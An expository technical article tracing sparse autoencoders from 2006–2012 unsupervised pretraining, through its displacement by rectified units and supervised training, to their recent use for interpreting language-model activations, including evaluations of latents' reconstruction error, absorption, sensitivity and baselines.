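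Zhou and Bau argue that single units are worth studying because they match recognizable concepts better than random directions do and because removing them has specific, predictable effects. This argument does not depend on local codes. In their networks, several units can respond to the same object, and each class depends on a group of units. Szegedy and Morcos put more weight on the information in combinations of units. These views are largely compatible, and the ski resort experiment supports a middle position, in which about 4% of a layer's units account for most of the network's ability to recognize one class.

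### Mixed units and superposition

Many units fit no single description. Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention one that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to both red and green peppers has several facets but isn't polysemantic, because the peppers belong together despite looking different. The boundary is not sharp, since white ellipsoids and jets may share a shape.

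One explanation is that the layer has enough room for its features but stores them along axes that don't line up with the units. A suitable rotation would then separate them. *Network Dissection* found fewer detectors in a network with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It tentatively suggested that this rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

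The superposition hypothesis, which became influential in the early 2020s, offers another explanation: the layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

We can read a feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes the units polysemantic, since the first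 unit's activation changes with all three features.

Larger layers have much more room for this. Two random directions in a layer of 256 units typically overlap by only about 1/√256, or 0.06. If 10 features with random directions are present, each at strength 1, the other nine disturb the reading of any one of them by about √(9/256), or 0.19. With 100 present, the disturbance is about 0.62, and the readings become unreliable. A layer can therefore store so many features only if they are sparse, with few present at once.

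The hypothesis may also explain why some units are clean. Overlap hurts performance more when features are common or important, so training may give those features their own units and leave rarer ones to share. Faces were common in the YouTube frames, which is consistent with a fairly clean face unit, though nobody has shown that this is why the unit is clean.

Results from wider layers only partly support the idea that crowding causes mixed units. If it does, adding units should produce more clean ones. *Network Dissection* reports that widening one layer from 256 to 768 units did produce many more detectors, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more concepts. The network may have had no use for further concepts, or its additional features may not have been on the list of concepts the paper tested for.

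The 2012 tests could easily have missed a mixed unit, one that responds to unrelated subjects. They compared cats with random pictures of everything else, so responses to a second subject would have added only a few errors. If the cat unit had also responded to every picture of some object that made up 1% of the distractors, its accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.65 percentage points. The unit's preferred image would probably still have shown a cat.

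The two explanations for mixed units call for different remedies. If the features lie along rotated axes, finding the right rotation is enough, with one direction per unit. If the layer holds more features than units, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, so researchers have to learn a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Later researchers used sparse autoencoders to do this.

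## Why pretraining with sparse autoencoders was abandoned

Since 2006, the main practical reason to learn features without labels had been to give a classifier better starting weights. Le and colleagues tested this by training their 2012 network to classify ImageNet photographs, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Even without pretraining, the network kept most of its lead over earlier results on the larger test.

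### The control in the 2012 paper

The network first learned from unlabeled images, this time from both YouTube and ImageNet. The researchers then added a yes-or-no classifier for each category on top of the highest layer. They trained these classifiers on half of the labeled ImageNet images, fine-tuned the whole network, and measured its accuracy on the other half. The control network started from random weights and learned only from the labeled images.

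| | 10,000 categories, 9 million images | 22,000 categories, 14 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Random starting weights | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The well-known 70% relative improvement is the increase in accuracy from the previous record of 9.3% to the network's 15.8%. The network gained 4.3 of those 6.5 percentage points without any pretraining. On the smaller dataset, it needed pretraining to beat the previous record, which it did by 2.5 points; without pretraining, it fell just short.

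The effect of pretraining differs less between the two columns than it appears to. In relative terms, pretraining raised accuracy by 19% on the smaller set and 16% on the larger one. The columns differ mainly because of the earlier records, which were set by different systems. The record for 22,000 categories was 44% lower than the one for 10,000, while the randomly started network's accuracy was only 16% lower.

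Pretraining's gain of 16% to 19% was useful, but its source is unclear. Some of it may have come from extra training on ImageNet pictures rather than from the YouTube frames. Le and colleagues don't report training errors, so readers can't tell whether pretraining made optimization easier or acted as a regularizer. They also didn't pretrain the network without the sparsity penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

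### Rectified units

Pretraining had become popular because deep sigmoid networks trained badly from random weights. Glorot and Bengio investigated why in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio replaced the sigmoid with the rectified unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, while a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

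This makes a large difference to backpropagation. With the usual random starting weights, error terms in a sigmoid network shrink to about 0.14 of their size at each layer. In a rectified network, about half the units are active at the start, and the factor is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12}\approx 0.41$$

The 1/3 comes from the size of the weights and the 1/2 from the inactive units. Error terms therefore shrink about 36-fold between the fifth hidden layer and the first, instead of more than 2,000-fold. By the same estimate, starting weights about 2.4 times as large would stop the shrinkage. Larger weights can push a sigmoid into a flat part of its curve, which an active rectified unit does not have.

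Glorot and colleagues compared rectified units with tanh units, whose curve is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. Most of the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They pretrained some networks with denoising autoencoders and started the others from random weights.

| Test error | Tanh, random start | Tanh, pretrained | Rectified, random start | Rectified, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
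| MNIST digits | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
| Distorted characters | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |
| NORB toys, cluttered version | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |

Pretraining helped the tanh networks on all four sets. It did not help the rectified networks on characters and toys, the two largest sets, where rectified networks with random starting weights also beat the pretrained tanh networks. Glorot and colleagues concluded that rectified units gained almost nothing from pretraining. This slightly overstates the result for MNIST, where pretraining still prevented 23 errors in 10,000 digits. The CIFAR-10 networks are also weak evidence about good image classifiers, since they misclassified about half the photographs, compared with about a fifth for a single layer of K-means.

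Rectified units also supplied some of the sparseness that earlier methods had enforced with a penalty. With random starting weights, a weighted sum is about as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of the hidden activations are exactly zero. Training with a small L1 penalty raised this to between 68% and 83%. To test whether the extra zeros mattered, Glorot and colleagues trained 200 networks on MNIST with penalties of different strengths, including none. Accuracy hardly changed until about 85% of the activations were zero.

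Pretraining still helped when labels were scarce, even for rectified networks. On NORB, it helped a lot when only a small part of the training set was labeled, but the advantage disappeared when the whole set was labeled. Another test was to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews, with 10,000 labeled and 300,000 unlabeled reviews available for training. The root mean square error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at best 0.833 without it.

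Rectified units were one of several alternatives to pretraining. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) also lists carefully scaled starting weights, better optimization methods and convolutional designs. It concludes that pretraining was no longer necessary for the best results, though it still helped with optimization and generalization.

With these remedies, people no longer needed pretraining to get a deep network to train at all. The remedies don't explain the gain in the 2012 control, because its filter units were linear rather than sigmoid and it trained well enough from random weights to beat the earlier record on 22,000 categories.

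### AlexNet and labeled data

Later in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented the classifier now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers, rectified units and 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, with no unsupervised pretraining. Training took five to six days on two GPUs.

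A network of this size overfits easily. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits, so all the labels together carry about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters. Pretraining might have served as a regularizer here, but Krizhevsky and colleagues used two simpler methods:

- **Data augmentation** creates altered copies of the training images. They cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256, mirrored some of them, and varied the colors.
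- **Dropout** sets each hidden unit's activation to zero with probability 1/2 every time the network processes a training image, so that no unit can rely on particular other units. They applied it to the first two fully connected layers.

The network overfitted substantially when they left out either dropout or the random squares.

The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.8% reported by Le and colleagues is an accuracy, not an error rate, and comes from a different task. The competition had 1,000 classes instead of 22,000, and an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the five best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time under those rules, and less than 0.005% of the time in Le and colleagues' test. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. A single network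 had an error rate of 18.2%.

The two approaches can be compared fairly on the 2009 release of ImageNet, which has 10,184 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a version of their network with one more convolutional layer on half of these images, which is essentially the smaller test in the YouTube paper. Their network's first guess was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the pretrained network of Le and colleagues and 16.1% for the same network without pretraining. The two groups used different random splits of the images, but that has little effect on the scores.

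Pretraining had added 3.1 points on this task, while AlexNet, which was fully supervised, scored 16.5 points higher than the control network that started from random weights. Both groups trained on about 4.5 million labeled images, so the number of labels can't explain the gap. Total computing power isn't an obvious explanation either, since Google had a thousand machines. Shared filters probably helped a lot, because each filter in AlexNet learns from every position in an image instead of just one. But the two networks also differed in their units, regularization and depth, and no experiment separated these effects.

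AlexNet showed that a network could do very well without unsupervised pretraining, but it did not show that pretraining would have been useless. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out pretraining to keep their experiments simple and wrote that they expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the amount of labeled data.

They did use another kind of pretraining, based on labels instead of reconstruction. They trained one network on all 22,000 labeled categories and then fine-tuned it on the competition's 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary network, although the pretrained network also had an extra layer. Fine-tuning a pretrained network thus remained useful.

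### What reconstruction preserves

In 2006, Hinton and colleagues had modeled images because images carry far more information than labels. That makes the success of purely supervised training puzzling, and Valpola (2014), in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, called it somewhat embarrassing for the field. He explained that the two kinds of training have conflicting goals. An autoencoder has to keep as much information about its input as it can, while a classifier has to discard whatever doesn't help with the task.

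His example is a feature that indicates a face. This feature alone hardly improves a reconstruction, because the decoder also needs the face's position, size and orientation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, one with the value 1 and the rest 0. If the code carries no information and the decoder outputs zeros, the squared error is 1. If the code indicates only that a bright pixel exists, the decoder's best output is 0.1 everywhere, which gives an error of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. If the code also gives the position, the error is zero. Nearly all of the reduction in error depends on the position, which a classifier for "bright pixel present" should ignore.

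An autoencoder trained to minimize squared error can also discard details that matter. In the *Representation Learning* chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) show an autoencoder for a robotics task that left a ping-pong ball out of its reconstruction. The robot needed the ball's position, but the ball covered few pixels. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, omitting a ball that covers 30 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 adds 7.5 to the squared error, while an error of 0.02 in every pixel's brightness adds 16.

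Valpola proposed a "ladder network", which lets the upper layers drop detail. In an ordinary stack of autoencoders, the decoder rebuilds each layer's activations from the layer above. In the ladder network, it also receives the encoder's activations for the layer it is rebuilding:

$$\hat h^{(l-1)}=g\big(\hat h^{(l)}\big)\quad\text{becomes}\quad \hat h^{(l-1)}=g\big(\hat h^{(l)},\,h^{(l-1)}\big)$$

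In Valpola's network, shortcuts carry activations from each encoder layer to the decoder, so an upper layer can represent "face" while a lower one supplies the position. To keep the decoder from simply copying these activations, training adds noise to the encoder's input, and the decoder learns to remove it. Training also minimizes the error in reconstructing each layer's activations, because otherwise the shortcuts would leave the upper layers with little to learn. Valpola described his experiments as promising but preliminary.

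Valpola's argument applies only partly to the 2012 network. Its second and third stages had to reconstruct the pooled output of the stage below, not the original pixels, so they didn't need to preserve details that pooling had already removed. Keeping detail may also help early in training. In 2007, Bengio and colleagues found that layers pretrained with labels did worse than layers pretrained without them, perhaps because pretraining with labels discarded too much information too early. Valpola accepted that keeping as much information as possible makes sense before labels are available, but he objected to methods that continue to do so once labels show which features matter. Ordinary pretraining avoids that conflict by stopping before fine-tuning begins, but fine-tuning then makes no further use of the unlabeled images.

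### Gains with few and many labels

In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) tested how many labels it takes before pretraining stops helping. They trained a convolutional network of rectified units on CIFAR-10, always pretraining on all 50,000 training images but varying the number of labels for fine-tuning. In the runs below, they also shifted the training images slightly to create more examples.

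| Labels per class | Unlabeled images per label | Random start | Pretrained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 500 | 10 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

A second series of experiments tested each regularizer separately. Pretraining alone added 4.09 points with 100 labels per class but subtracted 0.67 points with 5,000. When every image had a label, pretraining helped in the first series and hurt in the second, by less than one point in each case.

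With 100 labels per class, pretraining helped more than either of the methods that replaced it, data augmentation (which added 2.67 points alone) and dropout (0.59 points). Combining all three added 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Pretraining also added 3.87 points on STL-10, which has 100 unlabeled images for every label in this setup, but only 1.69 points when the researchers also varied the colors of the training images.

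Paine and colleagues attribute the decline to the falling ratio of unlabeled to labeled images. But they kept the unlabeled set fixed, so the ratio fell only when the number of labels rose, and either could be the cause. The ImageNet results suggest that the number of labels per class matters. The 2012 network had only a few unlabeled images per labeled one, yet pretraining raised its accuracy by a relative 16% to 19%. It had about 320 to 450 labeled training images per category, which is closer to the second row of the table than to the last two.

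Their autoencoder had no sparsity penalty. They kept it from simply copying its input by using rectified units and fixing its biases at zero. The results are therefore evidence about pretraining by reconstruction, but they don't show whether a sparse autoencoder would have done better or worse.

By this time, supervised methods were also ahead on CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark. With all the labels, the best earlier method that used unsupervised learning in Paine and colleagues' comparison scored 82.9%, while a supervised network scored 90.65%. A practitioner with 5,000 labels per class had little reason to add a separate training stage to gain less than a percentage point.

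### What the participants said later

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who had helped develop pretraining, credited unsupervised learning with a "catalytic effect" in reviving interest in deep learning, but wrote that purely supervised learning had since overshadowed it. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* quotes this passage and objects that the review left out earlier work, including stacked autoencoders from 1987 and a 1995 paper that combined unsupervised pretraining with fine-tuning.

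Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their textbook that researchers had largely abandoned unsupervised pretraining outside language processing. Supervised networks with dropout or batch normalization did better than pretraining on medium-sized datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have about 5,000 or more labeled examples per class. On very small datasets, Bayesian methods could also do better than pretraining. In a study of models that predict chemical activity, pretraining was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many individual tasks.

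They also objected on practical grounds that pretraining has its own settings, and one often learns whether these were good only after fine-tuning. No single setting controls how strongly pretraining affects the classifier. If a network instead learns from labels and reconstruction at the same time, one number sets the weight of the reconstruction error, and lowering it reliably weakens the effect. The objection applies with some force to sparse autoencoders, which add two more settings, a sparsity target and a penalty weight.

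The textbook also revised the older theory of why pretraining worked. Researchers had thought that it led training to a better local minimum. By 2016 they no longer considered local minima a serious problem, and they knew that training usually stops before it reaches any minimum. Pretraining might still make otherwise inaccessible regions of weights reachable, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that they understood this poorly.

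In a new prologue and epilogue for a reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) said that many researchers had wrongly concluded from the failures of the 1980s that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights. They thought those networks had needed far more labeled data and computing power, and they called the labeled ImageNet collection the essential missing ingredient. This explains well why AlexNet was possible in 2012 and not in 1990, but it explains less well why AlexNet beat the pretrained YouTube network, which had as many labels on the shared test and far more machines.

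*Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, separates two effects of pretraining that earlier researchers had argued over. The effect on optimization mattered historically because it disproved the belief that deep networks were too hard to train, but rectified units and residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) made this effect much less relevant. The effect on generalization turned out to be very important for large models with plenty of unlabeled data, especially in language.

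### Prediction instead of sparse reconstruction

Language was the exception because unlabeled text is abundant and the usual raw encoding of a word contains very little information. That encoding is a list with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. All different words are therefore equally far apart, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as from "carburetor". Pixels already contain some information about similarity, so an image network has less to gain from learning a better encoding first.

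The successful language methods train a network to predict missing words from the words around them. This is self-supervised learning, in which the data themselves supply the right answer. The number of possible words is limited, so the network can compare all of them. If E(X, Y) is a score that should be low when word Y fits the context X, the probability of Y is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{e^{-E(X,Y)}}{\sum_{Y'}e^{-E(X,Y')}}$$

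Suppose there are only three candidates, "mat", "chair" and "idea", with scores of 0, 1 and 5. Their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If the missing word was "mat", training lowers its score and raises the others.

The same sum is impossible for images and video because there are far too many possible pictures. Contrastive learning instead uses a selection of wrong answers. A common version takes two altered copies of one photograph as a matching pair and copies of other photographs as the wrong answers. The network learns to give matching pairs low scores and mismatched pairs high ones. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say the main difficulty is deciding which wrong answers to use, and they count the method that trained restricted Boltzmann machines as an early way to do this. In this respect, contrastive learning continues one line of the 2006 work.

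Masked-image training continues another early idea, the denoising autoencoder. It hides part of a picture and trains the network to fill it in. In the 2011 experiments with rectified units, Glorot and colleagues set each pixel to zero with a probability of 25%. A network can often guess a single missing pixel from its neighbors, so later methods hide whole patches. Filling these in requires more knowledge of what the picture shows.

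Masked prediction and contrastive learning can work without a sparsity penalty. The penalty helps keep an autoencoder from copying its input, but a network that predicts a hidden word or patch cannot copy the answer, because it is not in the input. In contrastive learning, the mismatched pairs prevent a different shortcut, giving every image the same code. Practitioners also usually train all the layers together, rather than one at a time as in the greedy procedure.

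Networks still learn features for recognizable categories without labels. In 2026, Janini and Cichy found face-selective units in eight networks, all trained by self-supervision.

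## Training sparse autoencoders on the activations of a finished network

Since 2022, researchers have used sparse autoencoders for a new purpose, to describe what a layer of a trained network represents. They run a large amount of text through the network, usually a language model, and record the layer's activations. They then train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce those activations, leaving the original network unchanged. They treat the autoencoder's hidden units, called latents, as the description, and don't use its weights to initialize a classifier.

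Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of finished networks to address polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit in their own small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, the autoencoder needs more latents than the layer has units.

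Bricken and colleagues tried making language models themselves sparse during training, as Le and colleagues had done with their network in 2012, but the units still came out mixed, even in cases where only one could be active at a time. A small example shows why. Suppose a network has one hidden unit that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right word. If the unit switches on only for A, the network can give the right word a probability of 1 in that case and ⅓ in the others, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit switches on for both A and B, the probability is always ½, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed unit therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. Squared error does not necessarily favour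 mixed units, which is one reason to train a separate autoencoder afterwards.

### A penalty on every input

Let x be the list of activations that the layer produces for one piece of text. In Bricken and colleagues' version, latent i has an activation fᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

ReLU is the rectified unit, W_e holds the encoding weights, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training minimizes

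$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The second term is an L1 penalty because the activations are never negative. Fixing the length of the directions prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

| | Version with a KL sparsity target | Version for interpreting a network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels of an image patch | Activations of a trained network's layer |
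| Hidden layer | Often narrower than the input | Usually wider, up to 256 times in Bricken and colleagues' experiments |
| Hidden units | Sigmoid, never exactly zero | Rectified, exactly zero on most inputs |
| Sparsity rule | Acts on each unit's average over all inputs | Usually acts on the activations for each input |
| Silent units | The penalty pushes them back towards the target | An L1 penalty does nothing for them, so researchers reset them |
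| Success | Edge filters, accuracy of a later classifier | No single agreed measure |

The L1 penalty makes latent activations too small. Suppose an input consists of a single feature with strength s, and one latent has exactly the right direction. If that latent's activation is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and one of strength 0.1 gets an activation of zero.

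Two common alternatives, the top-k rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder and the JumpReLU unit, avoid this shrinkage. Each JumpReLU unit has its own learned threshold and outputs its full weighted sum when that sum exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature of strength 1 would keep an activation of 1. Unlike top-k, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from input to input.

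The number of latents allowed to be active, k, matters a great deal, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. In an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, top-k training recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so recovery can't be checked this way.

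Latents can also die, as units did in the k-sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues periodically find latents that have been inactive for many training steps and reset each one's encoding weights to match an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Group Bias Adaptation, a newer method in the survey, is closer to the old activity target because it is designed to cover a chosen range of activation frequencies. On artificial data, it recovered all the features when that range was right and 3.9% when it was wrong. A frequency target is therefore a strong assumption about the data, as it was in 2010.

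### From artificial data to language models

In an early test in 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues found that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the features of data whose features were already known. Olshausen and Field had begun in the same way, with artificial images built from known components. Success on such data shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold inside a language model.

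Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, extended this work to real models, the largest with 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list, with 512 entries in the smaller model.

Thousands of latents are too many to inspect by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automatic score. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses that description to predict the latent's activations on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers published the first five latents from one layer, whose order is arbitrary. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and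 words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning it did not predict the latent's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents per layer with the original units, random directions, principal components and independent components. The latents' automatic scores were far higher overall, but the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, although it had trained on less data, and in the last layer the latents were barely better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that the scoring method may be part of the reason, because latents near the output are often easier to explain by what they cause than by what activates them.

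They therefore also tested effects. A model that reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". They ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents' activations c̄, and copied a few of them into the original run:

$$x'=x+\sum_{j\in F}(\bar c_j-c_j)\,d_j$$

Here c is a latent's activation in the original run and F is the set of copied latents. The formula adds only the difference between the two runs, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in x. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions closer to "Vanessa" than copying the same number of principal components did.

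Bricken and colleagues worked at a larger scale. Their language model had a single transformer layer (the standard building block of such models), with 512 hidden units in the part they studied. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded lists of activations, and examined a run with 4,096 latents in detail. The latents looked sharper to them when they used more training data. They considered methods for finding a sparse code that are stronger than a single pass through an encoder, but worried that these might extract features the model cannot use. A single pass has about the same power as one of the model's own layers.

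In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer. Like the cat unit of 2012, this was a striking demonstration, but it did not show how well the typical latent works.

### How much the latents leave out

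Bricken and colleagues listed three requirements for a good set of latents. People should be able to describe when each latent is active, its effects on later layers should fit that description, and the latents together should explain much of what the layer does. The researchers looked for a single number to measure success but found none they considered satisfactory.

The third requirement proved hard to meet. Researchers can test an autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with its reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that, with the best autoencoders of the time, this replacement usually made a model as poor as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is a rough extrapolation in a forum comment, and converting a loss into computing power is difficult.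 But the reconstruction error is clearly large enough to matter, and researchers who study several layers at once have to insert several autoencoders, each with its own error.

An autoencoder can also have a good average score while its most heavily used latents remain mixed, because the average counts every latent equally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation on an input, in hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of latents each. The ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. The latents with the largest shares were less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another.

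### When a latent misses its own concept

A latent can fail to activate on some examples of its own concept, as the 2012 cat neuron did. Researchers usually describe a latent by showing passages that activate it, which cannot show the examples it misses. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activated almost only on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows. But the latent stayed inactive on many other apostrophes, including those in words like "we'll" and "don't", which activated other latents.

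In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably latents activate on similar text. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activate it. They used no written description of the latent, so a bad description could not lower the result.

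They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in an autoencoder trained on activations from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of these, 2,061 were suitable for testing, and 1,347 of those had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Among these well-described latents, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 responded to at most a fifth.

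To check whether the passages themselves were at fault, people judged 62 that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing where they came from. They called 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent, so faulty passages don't explain most of the failures.

Most latents did well on this test, which is easier than the 2012 one. Each latent only had to respond to passages like those that already activated it, while the cat unit was tested on photographs from an independent collection. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the latents in the widest autoencoders. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity was also lower when fewer latents were active at a time.

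The sparsity penalty can produce both trends. Suppose "mathematics" and "algebra" are features with perpendicular directions, each of strength 1, and a passage about algebra contains both. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Under a top-k rule, the combined latent takes up one of the k active slots instead of two. Training therefore favors the combined latent if a spare latent is available, and the "mathematics" latent stays inactive on algebra. Chanin and colleagues named this effect absorption. It explains why someone who monitors the "mathematics" latent can find it inactive even though the model has represented mathematics.

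### Different dictionaries, different units

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that latents are a network's natural parts. An autoencoder with two latents may keep mathematics and algebra separate. One with three may add a latent for the combination, and a wider one can split algebra into narrower topics. All of these are reasonable descriptions of the same activations, and the researcher's choice of width determines which one the autoencoder learns. Patrick Leask and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*.

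Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model consists of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They did find similar latents in different models, which they took as a hint that some features are more than an artifact of one network. Such features can still be described at more than one scale, just as a map of a country's regions and a map of its towns can both be accurate. A count of a model's features, or a claim to have found the latent for a concept, therefore depends partly on the scale chosen.

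### Untrained networks and simple baselines

Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the 2012 control, a comparison with an untrained network, to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on randomized language models got average interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained models in several of the settings tested.

A random network still gives similar activations to two occurrences of the same word, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word, and the latent will be easy to describe. A high score alone therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, though the latents of a trained model may still be meaningful. The 2012 accuracy test passed this control more convincingly, perhaps because no simple property of the pixels picks out faces.

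Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents help with a practical task. They assembled 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each question they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the latents of an autoencoder for that model. The latents gave no overall advantage, even with few labels, noisy labels or very unequal classes. The result with few labels is the most informative, because unsupervised pretraining had helped image classifiers most when labels were scarce. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of unlabeled text, so the autoencoder may have had little to add.

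In a second evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods beat latents at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat latents at making a model write about a given concept. The survey describes a similar gap in controlling which language a model answers in. Adding a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while the version with latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

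Successfully changing a model's behavior is weaker evidence of how the model works than it appears. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that works roughly as follows. Suppose the first of two numbers in a layer is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second number affects the output but is normally 0. The direction (0.71, 0.71) appears to track the answer, because the reading along it is 0.71 in one case and −0.71 in the other. Shifting (1, 0) along this direction until the reading is −0.71 gives (0, −1). This changes the output, but only through the second number, which the network had not been using. The experiment proves that the direction can control the answer, but provides no evidence of how the network normally arrives at it.

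### Discovery and detection

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In each of these tasks, the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect or change it. If someone already has labeled examples of happy tweets, it makes sense to train a classifier directly on the activations, because the autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain more information about the tweet than the activations it came from.

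They argue that latents are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, an editor who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers can train an autoencoder on numerical representations of many headlines, find the latents that best predict the number of clicks, and have a language model describe them. In one collection of headlines, these latents included protests, economic inequality and direct requests. An ordinary classifier might predict the clicks just as well, but it would not give the editor a list of possible reasons.

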